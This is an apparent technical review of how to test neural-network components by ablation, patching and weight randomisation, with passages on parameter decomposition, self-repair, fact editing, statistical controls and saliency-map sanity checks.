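The digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues still classified about 95% of images correctly with their third layer reset to its starting weights. If that layer instead output the same constant for every image, the networks would give the same answer every time, because they have no residual connections. They would be right about a tenth of the time, or slightly more with the best constant. Re-initialisation can do less damage than even the least harmful total ablation because the re-initialised layer's output still depends on the image.

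Re-randomising the same layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than always predicting the same class, although most of the information probably survived. Accuracy this low can therefore mean either that the information is gone or that the next layer can't use it.

Activation methods can also target a single token. For example, a patch can change the head's output at only the last token. Randomising a weight matrix changes the head's output at every token, including "Mary", "store" and "apple", because the same matrix processes them all.

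### Where the two kinds of change coincide

Some activation ablations are identical to changes in the weights. An attention layer with $H$ heads adds the following to the residual stream at token $i$, apart from any bias:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, z_i^h$$

The vector $z_i^h$ is what head $h$ has gathered from other tokens, and $W_O^h$ is the head's part of the output matrix. Setting $z_i^h$ to zero at every token removes the head's term from the sum, and so does setting $W_O^h$ to zero, whatever the input. The model's predictions are therefore exactly the same whether an experimenter zero-ablates the head or zeroes its output weights.

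Zeroing the head's query and key weights gives all tokens the same attention score, so the head still contributes, using a plain average of the values of all the tokens it can see. Zeroing its value weights does remove its contribution if there is no value bias, but in many current models several heads share the same value matrix, so this would also remove the contributions of the other heads in the group. Bair and colleagues note that all six models they studied share matrices in this way.

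Mean and optimal ablation also have equivalents in the weights. The experimenter can zero $W_O^h$ and add the original $W_O^h$ times the mean or optimal value of $z^h$ to the layer's bias, as long as that value is the same at every token. Resample ablation and patching have no such equivalent, because the inserted value comes from a run on another input.

Replacing a weight matrix $W$ with a random matrix $R$ changes the activation from $Wx$ to $Rx$ on every input. In practice, this differs from activation methods, which normally insert a constant or a value that the trained network produced.

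### Ablating learned directions in the weights

Heads and layers may not be the right units to ablate, since one head can take part in several calculations and one calculation can involve several heads. Parameter decomposition tries to find better units in the weights themselves. In the most developed version, from a group led by the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple terms:

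$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term reads its input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. For example, if $V_c = (1, 0)$ and $U_c = (0, 2)$, the term doubles the first input number and adds the result to the second output number. A matrix can have more terms than rows or columns, and training determines the directions.

A second network predicts how important each term is at each token, with a value $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the term by a mask

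$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

An essential term ($g = 1$) always stays at full strength. A term with $g = 0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with $g = 0.4$ has a strength of 0.7 if $r = 0.5$. Training adjusts the terms and the predicted importances together to keep the masked model's predictions close to the original's while making the importances as low as possible.

Some values of $r$ are uniform random draws, while others come from a search for the values that do the most damage. The randomness only determines how much of each learned term remains. No term receives random weights, so the method does not test whether random values could serve the same function as a learned term.

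Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced the uniform draws in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and tested them on very small networks with known mechanisms. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, an earlier method from the same year, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, and each part took up as much memory as the whole network. For language models, random draws alone were too lenient, because without the search for harmful masks during training, a later search could find masks that made the predictions worse than random.

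The masks have to cover partial ablations and different combinations because terms can cancel out. Suppose one term raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing just one shifts the score by 5, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so testing them only together would make both look unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 terms were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The loss was 2.71 for the original model, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the terms rated as having some importance.

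Deliberately harmful masks did much more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such masks and 40.2 after 320 steps. Zeroing all the model's weight matrices gives about 67.2, so the worst masks found did more than half as much damage as that, even though they could only weaken terms that the method did not rate as essential.

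Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused terms each add noise of either +0.1 or −0.1 to a score. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of about 1. A search that removes all the negative terms and keeps the roughly 50 positive ones gives a total of about 5. This would change the prediction even though the model was not using any of the terms. It is unclear how much of the measured damage arises this way.

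They also argue that working with weights avoids the need to choose a baseline for activations, but the method does use a baseline, which is zero. A term's contribution to the output is $U_c\,(V_c^\top x)$, so multiplying the term by $m$ is the same as multiplying the single activation $V_c^\top x$ by $m$. Removing the term completely is therefore zero ablation of that activation.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example in which a model assigns a closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7% after "< u , v". Removing one term from an MLP matrix lowers this to 15.8%, removing one from another MLP matrix lowers it to 24.3%, and removing both lowers it to 4.6%. The model then predicts other delimiters, such as a round bracket, so these two terms seem to help specify which kind of bracket to close. Randomising either whole matrix would also damage thousands of other terms.

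For the same prediction, removing all but one of the relevant terms in the last attention layer's output matrix lowers the probability only to 49.8%. Removing the remaining term essentially destroys the prediction. The researchers think this term mainly helps set the usual size of the activations and has no sophisticated role. If so, zeroing it removes something close to a constant, and mean ablation would probably do much less damage.

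### Questions that only one method can answer

Patching is better for finding out what information a component carries. Suppose randomising a head's output weights makes GPT-2 small worse at choosing between "Mary" and "John". The head might have carried information about who gave the apple, it might have supplied a constant that later layers need, or the random output might have disrupted other calculations. A patch that changes only the giver's name, at one token, can separate the first explanation from the other two.

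But patching can't show whether a component needed to learn its weights. In a plain digit classifier, copying any layer's entire output from a run on an image of a 7 into a run on an image of a 3 makes the network give the answer it gave for the 7, because the next layer receives only that output. Patching therefore has a 100% effect at every layer. Re-initialising the first layer, however, lowers accuracy by 39.9 percentage points, while re-initialising the third lowers it by only 1.9. The information passes through both layers, but the network depends far more on what the first one learned.

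Patching can also miss components that produce the same output on both prompts. Bair and colleagues found a few heads that Llama 3.1 8B relies on for almost everything. Zeroing one head in the second layer lowered average accuracy by 81.3 points on mathematics and 63.4 on programming, and often made the model repeat a single sentence of its reasoning. If such a head gives the same output for both versions of the Mary and John sentence, patching it has no effect. Zeroing the head or randomising its weights would show that the model depends on it.

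Researchers sometimes select components with a form of patching, then ablate them as a check. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. They compared runs on answers from a reasoning model and from its base model, and used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. They then zeroed five to ten of the selected heads. This lowered a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

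The competition has 30 problems, so these changes amount to one fewer problem solved and four more. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the new heads may confuse the model. But zeroing heads selected for factual questions also raised the larger model's score, to 50.0%, so the improvement is not specific to the reasoning heads. In the smaller model, zeroing the factual-question heads lowered the score to zero on all four benchmarks. The smaller model did not depend most on the heads that best distinguished the two kinds of answer.

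## What follows from a small effect, and what from a large one?

A small effect means that a network can do without a component's learned values on the examples tested, as long as every other component is intact. The effect may be larger on other examples, as Muller and colleagues found when they tested an English parser in other languages. It may also be larger once other components are damaged, because two components can do the same job.

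### Two parts that can replace each other

The two signals from the patching example, $a$ and $b$, are normally 1 and become 0 when an experimenter removes them. The first network outputs the larger signal, $\max(a,b)$, and the second outputs the smaller.

| Signals left in place | Output if the larger counts | Output if the smaller counts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b$ | 1 | 0 |
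| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, removing both signals changes the output completely, but removing only one has no effect. An experimenter who tests one part at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the network needs neither. In the second network, removing either signal eliminates the whole output, so the two scores add up to 2, although the whole output counts as only 1.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides the total exactly. The experimenter removes the parts one after another in a random order and records how far the output falls when each part goes. A part's Shapley value is its average fall over all orders:

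$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[v(S_\pi(i)) - v(S_\pi(i)\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the order of removal, $S_\pi(i)$ is the set of parts still in place just before part $i$ is removed, and $v$ is the output with only those parts. In the first network, removing one signal leaves the output unchanged, and then removing the other lowers it by 1. Each signal is removed first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½. If $b$ were only 0.6, removing $a$ would lower the output by 0.4 when $a$ is removed first and by 1 when it is removed second. The value of $a$ would be the average, 0.7, and the value of $b$ would be the remaining 0.3.

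Each signal in the second network also has a Shapley value of ½, although that network needs both signals and the first needs only one. The single and joint results are therefore still needed to tell the two networks apart. Calculating exact Shapley values also takes a lot of computation, since 144 attention heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ possible subsets. *DAAF* (2026) estimates the same kind of average from a sample of orders to predict which edits would improve an AI agent. Even with sampling, each order of 144 heads takes 144 evaluations, most on a network that has already lost many heads and may no longer work normally.

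Randomising a replaceable part can do damage that removing it doesn't. If random weights turn $a$ into a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it exceeds $b=1$ and changes the output in 16% of draws. With a standard deviation of 3, it does so in 37%.

### Layers and heads tested together

A network that still works after any one of several layers is randomised often fails when all of them are randomised together. Zhang and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 units. It still worked when they reset any single layer after the first to its starting weights, but failed when they reset all these layers at once. Resetting two out of every three layers worked slightly better, and resetting every other layer worked well, so about half of the layers could be reset together.

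Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues reset every block except the first in each stage. An 18-layer network, in which this meant resetting four blocks, still performed fairly well, but deeper networks did not. In a 50-layer network, resetting only blocks in the first and last stages reduced the damage a little, and resetting alternate blocks reduced it more.

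The experiments don't show whether a trained layer between two random ones repairs some of the damage, because resetting every other layer also means resetting fewer layers. A fairer comparison would reset the same number of layers in both cases, next to each other in one and spread out in the other.

If a network survives the reset of any single layer but fails when several are reset together, that doesn't prove the layers can replace each other. Suppose each layer makes a unique contribution, the right class leads the next by 3 points, and each reset lowers the lead by 0.5. Any five resets leave the answer unchanged, but seven reverse it. Accuracy doesn't reflect this gradual loss because it changes only when the answer does, so the lead should be measured too. If the lead falls by the sum of the single effects, small losses are accumulating. If it falls by much more, some layers were probably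 compensating for the loss of others.

In a clearer case, from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small language model with 51 million weights on simple stories, some of which contained a secret code word that the model later had to repeat. During training, the outputs of four heads in the first layer began to vary much more with the content of the story. Xu zeroed these heads separately and together, and zeroed four other heads from the same layer as a control.

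| Heads zeroed | Accuracy on the code word | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four control heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 | 3.963 |

The four single effects add up to 0.366, but zeroing all four heads together lowers accuracy by 0.692, almost twice as much. Testing the heads only one at a time would have made head 3 look nearly irrelevant. Calculating the heads' Shapley values would require the accuracy for all 16 subsets of the four, and the table gives six of these.

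The control rules out the possibility that losing any four heads would have this effect. Randomising the control heads raised the loss on ordinary text almost as much as randomising the selected heads did, but left performance on the code-word task intact. However, the control is only one of the 495 possible sets of four among the layer's other 12 heads, and 495 is few enough to test them all.

The result is also specific to one training run. In a second run with different starting weights, Xu's method selected four heads in the last two layers. Zeroing them lowered that model's accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while zeroing the four first-layer heads selected in the original run lowered it to 0.251. Xu concludes that the second model used both groups. The comparison includes only random heads from the last two layers, so a control with other first-layer heads would strengthen that conclusion.

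### How later components compensate

When a component of a language model is removed, later components often make up for part of the damage within the same forward pass. Researchers call this self-repair. They measure it using the component's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to a token's logit. The model calculates the token's probability from this logit. If nothing else changed, removing a component with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later changes have restored 0.3.

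McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. The effect was strongest for the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the most likely token and did so less after the ablation.

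Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary training text. The amount of repair varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. An experimenter therefore can't treat the 70% as a general correction factor and divide every measured effect by 0.3 to recover the component's true contribution.

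Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation step alone. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. If the rest of the stream has length 9 and the head adds 1 in the same direction, removing the head reduces the length from 10 to 9, and normalisation amplifies the remaining signal by 11%.

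Random weights can reverse this effect. If they replace the head's output with a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream, the total length becomes $\sqrt{81+25}=10.3$, and normalisation shrinks the useful signal by 3%. If the random vector has length 1, normalisation still amplifies the signal by about 10%. A head's measured importance can therefore depend on whether the replacement triggers this kind of repair.

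Self-repair could mean that a backup switches on after damage, or that a component which always cancelled part of the ablated one's output now has nothing to cancel. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 60% of whatever the head adds, so that together they contribute 2. Removing the head lowers the logit by 2, which is the head's correct net contribution, though the neuron seems to have repaired the other 3. If the neuron instead does nothing until the head is removed and then adds 3, the logit also falls by 2, but the ablation understates the head's contribution, which was 5 in the intact model.

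A single ablation can't distinguish these cases, but a gradual one can. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used pairs of statements, one true and one false, in four language models. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on the other, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. A backup would do little until the signal became weak enough and then switch on. A standing opponent would change in proportion:

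$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 after a full swap. The constant $c$ is the unit's contribution at the halfway point, and the slope $\gamma$ is negative if the unit opposes the neurons' signal. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two others, explaining 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model.

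This favours standing opposition, but almost all the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also examined a well-studied group of heads in GPT-2 small, and seven of the ten they could test followed the same rule. In their main task, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest for single heads.

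Layers also partly cancel each other in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and appeared by about a fifth of the way through.

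Deleting the first of two such layers may therefore do little harm partly because the second would have cancelled some of its output. The effect of randomising the first layer is less clear. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels its predecessor's output in some directions and reinforces it in others. A random output spreads over all directions, so the next layer would probably cancel only part of it.

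### Large effects without a location

A large effect shows that the network fails when a component has the wrong values. It doesn't show that the component performs the function that failed, because everything later in the network may depend on its output.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated the problem in a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked each time whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games when disabled.

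The chip's transistors implement simple operations such as adding two binary digits. If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that is because the game happens to need a particular operation when it starts and the other two games don't. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might call this a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording conclude that the result is weak evidence about the transistor's role and probably wouldn't carry over to other games.

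The 1,565 transistors with no effect weren't necessarily useless either. A game might need one of them after it has started, or another program might. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation, because its behaviour would then depend on fewer functions. This is an argument for testing language models on narrow tasks as well as broad ones such as predicting ordinary text.

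The comparison with the chip is limited because most transistors handle single bits, no residual connection carries a signal past a broken one, and the chip had no training in which other parts could learn some of the same functions. But it would be the same mistake to randomise a layer, see the model fail at arithmetic, and conclude that the layer does arithmetic. The layer might instead keep activations at their usual scale or mark the boundaries between words.

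### Finding a fact and changing it

If an ablation or patching experiment revealed where a model stores a fact, we would expect that to be the best place to edit the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the experimenter adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The experimenter then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

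The edit used ROME, a method that makes a small calculated change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a false answer. Success was measured as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds the right place to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

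ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four editing methods on five versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

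In the view of Hase et al., causal tracing shows which activations carry the information, while editing depends on where a change can override it, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. They also credit tracing with showing which token's activations matter most for recalling a fact, and ROME works better at that token than elsewhere.

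Later work suggests that the answer depends on the model and on what one compares. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers. Inaccurate tracing probably doesn't explain the lower correlation, since ablating the MLP layers and using a gradient-based method both identified the same layers as tracing.

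The high correlation in LLaDA comes from comparing layers with each other. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether tracing can predict, for a given layer, which facts are easy to change, so the correlation doesn't contradict their findings.

If randomising one matrix stops a model from recalling a fact, recall of that fact depends on that matrix. Editing other weights may still be an easier way to change the fact, and a successful edit to those weights would not prove that they stored the fact.

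### Controls for a causal claim

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the details of an ablation. The main experiments test GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on a simple copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth.

An ablation must first change the part it is meant to test. Huang found a mistake in an existing program for zeroing attention heads. It zeroed part of the attention layer's output, after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 2 and 1, and the output matrix has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), so the layer's output is (5, 5). Zeroing the first head before the mixing gives (3, 1). Zeroing the first output number gives (0, 5), which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the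 rest.

On the copying task, importance scores from the faulty method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang calls this a natural mistake but found it in only one program, so it is unclear how common it is.

An experimenter can make the same mistake with random weights by randomising the wrong slice of the output matrix. In this report's notation, each head corresponds to certain columns of that matrix, but the standard GPT-2 software stores the transpose, where they are rows. Because the matrix is square, the mistake causes no error message. The experimenter can catch it by confirming that every other head's output still reaches the residual stream unchanged.

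The measure must also be able to show an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right, so a head could matter a lot for the model's confidence without much effect on accuracy. The model got none of the simple addition problems right, so accuracy couldn't fall. Huang scored the heads by the log probability the model gave the right answer, which could still change in both cases.

Choosing the heads with the highest scores also biases their average upward. Even if none of the 144 heads mattered and each score were just noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the five highest scores would average about 0.22. Huang therefore chose the top five heads using 100 examples and measured their effects on 100 others. Their average effect on the new examples was 0.412 nats. If the original scores had been only noise, it would have been near zero.

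Finally, Huang compared this effect with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. The averages were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and no set in either group reached 0.412. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1},$$

which is 0.001 here. With only three control sets, it could never be lower than 0.25.

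These controls show that the five heads matter more than most for copying, but not that they specialise in it. Zeroing them also harmed addition. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, which about 8% of random sets matched or exceeded ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may do general processing that many tasks need. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the chosen heads seemed more specific to copying ($p = 0.001$).

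The design also does not solve the problem of replaceable parts. Huang zeroed heads one at a time and averaged the scores, both for the chosen heads and for the controls. Scoring 1,000 control sets this way takes almost no extra computation, because the single-head scores already exist. Zeroing all five heads in a set together would reveal overlap between them, but would require a new run for every control set.

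### Importance scores that depend on the measurement

Errors in importance scores matter in practice when engineers use the scores to decide what to prune. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering school mathematics problems. Mishra replaced each attention head's output with its average, scored the head by how much the loss rose, and then removed the heads with the lowest scores.

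Loss on the final answer can hide a head's importance, because the model has usually stated the answer at the end of its reasoning and only has to copy it. The loss is then almost zero and most heads hardly affect it, which is the ceiling problem again in a continuous measure. In the two models with 1.5 billion weights, pruning about 12–13% of the heads by their effect on this loss left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than pruning the same number by their effect on the reasoning. Results for the two larger models varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

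Single neurons were even harder to score. In one of the smaller models, the median effect of ablating one neuron was 0.000024 nats, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. Mishra ranked the neurons twice, using separate halves of the data, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons.

The effects of removing single neurons also didn't sum to the effect of removing them together. Mishra tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. In every group, the single effects summed to a decrease in loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases. Adding up tiny measured effects can therefore give the wrong sign for the combined effect, as well as the wrong size.

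An experiment in Mishra's appendix illustrates the risk of using too few controls. In each of the two models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, Mishra ablated the head with the highest score. Accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. As controls, Mishra ablated three randomly chosen heads from the early layers of each model. In the smaller model, none of these ablations lowered accuracy by more than 3.2 points. In the larger one, two had almost no effect, but the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points.

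Mishra draws no conclusion from this preliminary test, but it shows how easily an experimenter could miss such a head. If one in 20 early heads were this important, three random draws would include none of them 86% of the time, and the top-scoring head would look unique. Such heads plausibly exist, since Bair and colleagues found a few in Llama 3.1 8B that the model relies on for almost everything.

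### The same controls with random weights

A randomisation test needs two kinds of repetition. Repeating the random draw for one component shows how much the measured damage depends on the draw. If the damage has a standard deviation of 12 points between draws, the average of three draws has a standard error of 6.9 points, and the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 1.2 points. The experimenter also has to randomise many different heads to find out whether others are as important as the one whose randomisation caused 45 points of damage, because even 100 draws for one control head measure only that head's importance.

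There may not be enough controls to test a whole layer. Pythia-1B has 16 blocks, so each block's first MLP matrix has only 15 others to compare with, all at different depths. Even if randomising one of them did more damage than randomising any of the others, the p-value would be 1/16, or about 0.06. Training several networks from different starting weights can show whether the same position is critical each time, but takes a lot of compute. Randomising equal numbers of neurons in different layers provides more comparisons, but it tests groups of neurons rather than layers.

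The chosen component and its controls should also both receive norm-matched random weights, so that the replacements are comparable. Matching the norms doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, but measuring how much each component's output changes would reveal any differences.

Complete randomisation often pushes accuracy to the floor, as it did for every layer of Mason-Williams and colleagues' digit classifiers, which makes it impossible to rank the layers. A graded test avoids this by mixing the trained matrix $W$ with a random matrix $R$ of the same norm:

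$$W_\rho = \rho\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,R$$

A large random matrix is almost uncorrelated with $W$, so the mixture has nearly the same norm at every value of $\rho$. The mixture's correlation with the trained weights is approximately $\rho$, which runs from 1 for the intact matrix to 0 for a completely random one. The table gives made-up accuracies for two layers.

| Correlation with the trained weights | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
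|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 97% | 45% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Layer B | 97% | 96% | 88% | 41% | 10% |

The columns before the last one show that the network needs fairly exact values in layer A but only roughly correct ones in layer B. An experimenter who tested only the last column would conclude only that both layers are critical.

The same mixture makes it easier to look for parts that can replace each other, because randomising two components at $\rho = 0.6$ may do measurable damage without destroying the network. The experimenter randomises each alone and then both together, using the same random matrices each time, and checks whether the joint rise in loss exceeds the sum of the two separate rises. Pythia-1B has 64 attention and MLP matrices, counting four per block, which makes 2,016 pairs. Testing them all is feasible for a model of this size, but there are 41,664 groups of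 three.

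## What does it show when an interpretability method works equally well on random weights?

Randomising weights can also test the methods that researchers use to explain networks. The experimenter applies a method to a trained network and to a randomised copy, then compares the two explanations. If they are much the same, they don't depend on what the network learned, so they can't be evidence about it. If they differ, the method responds to the weights in some way, but its explanation of the trained network could still be wrong.

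### Saliency maps on randomised networks

The best-known version is the model parameter randomisation test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows which pixels influenced a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a class's score would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. For the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights always changes the map.

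Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the network layer by layer, from the output layer down, and made a new map at each step. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained. In both versions, a method fails if its maps hardly change. They used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

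| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates the gradient for each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolution's channels, weighted by their average gradients | Passes |
| Guided Backprop | Calculates the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | Fails |
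| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient over faded copies of the image, then multiplies by the pixel values | Mixed |

The mixed results arise because these methods multiply by the image itself. Here is gradient × input for four pixels, with made-up gradients:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
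| Trained network: gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trained network: map | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Random network: gradient | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Random network: map | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

The gradients have little in common, but both maps have small values at dark pixels and large values at bright ones. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.8 without the signs and 0.2 with them. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible, although the signed correlation had fallen to zero almost immediately. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply which found that Integrated Gradients passes the sanity check if the experimenter keeps the signs.

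Whether GradCAM passes also depends on the measure of similarity between maps. On Inception v3, its maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed, by the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch.

The maps from Guided Backprop look much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. They can still seem convincing, because people expect a bird classifier to use the outline of the bird. Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one small filter to show how edges can appear without training. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible in the map even if the filter is random.

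The way Guided Backprop alters gradients may be the main problem. In the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

### When an accurate map should stay the same

A saliency method can fail the randomisation test because the same map is reasonable for both the trained network and the random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A map that highlights the digit therefore makes sense for both networks, since even the random network's output can vary only with those pixels. They call this confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the test.

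They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should use different pixels from a random one. In one, half of the digits are missing their bottom half, and the network has to detect which ones. In another, each image contains two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

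These results refute the general claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model, but the method is still uninformative on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where its maps look the same for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example maps, so it is unclear how consistently the method succeeds on their tasks. They conclude more broadly that, with suitable tasks, the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones.

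An accurate saliency map can also stay the same when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of those lower layers, it can't affect the layers above them, so the map should leave that pixel dark however random the upper layers are.

Binder and colleagues also show that strongly active units usually remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. When the active group's total contribution is positive, the other group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The areas of the image that activate the trained layers most therefore tend to dominate the map before and after randomisation.

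Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a 34-layer residual network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. They made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The maps hardly changed, which was the right result because the network was still making nearly the same predictions. The robustness that Zhang and colleagues found in residual blocks can therefore make an accurate explanation method look insensitive.

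### Why random dots pass

A program that ignores the network and draws random dots will pass the test, because it draws a different map every time. One factor of the structural similarity index for two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

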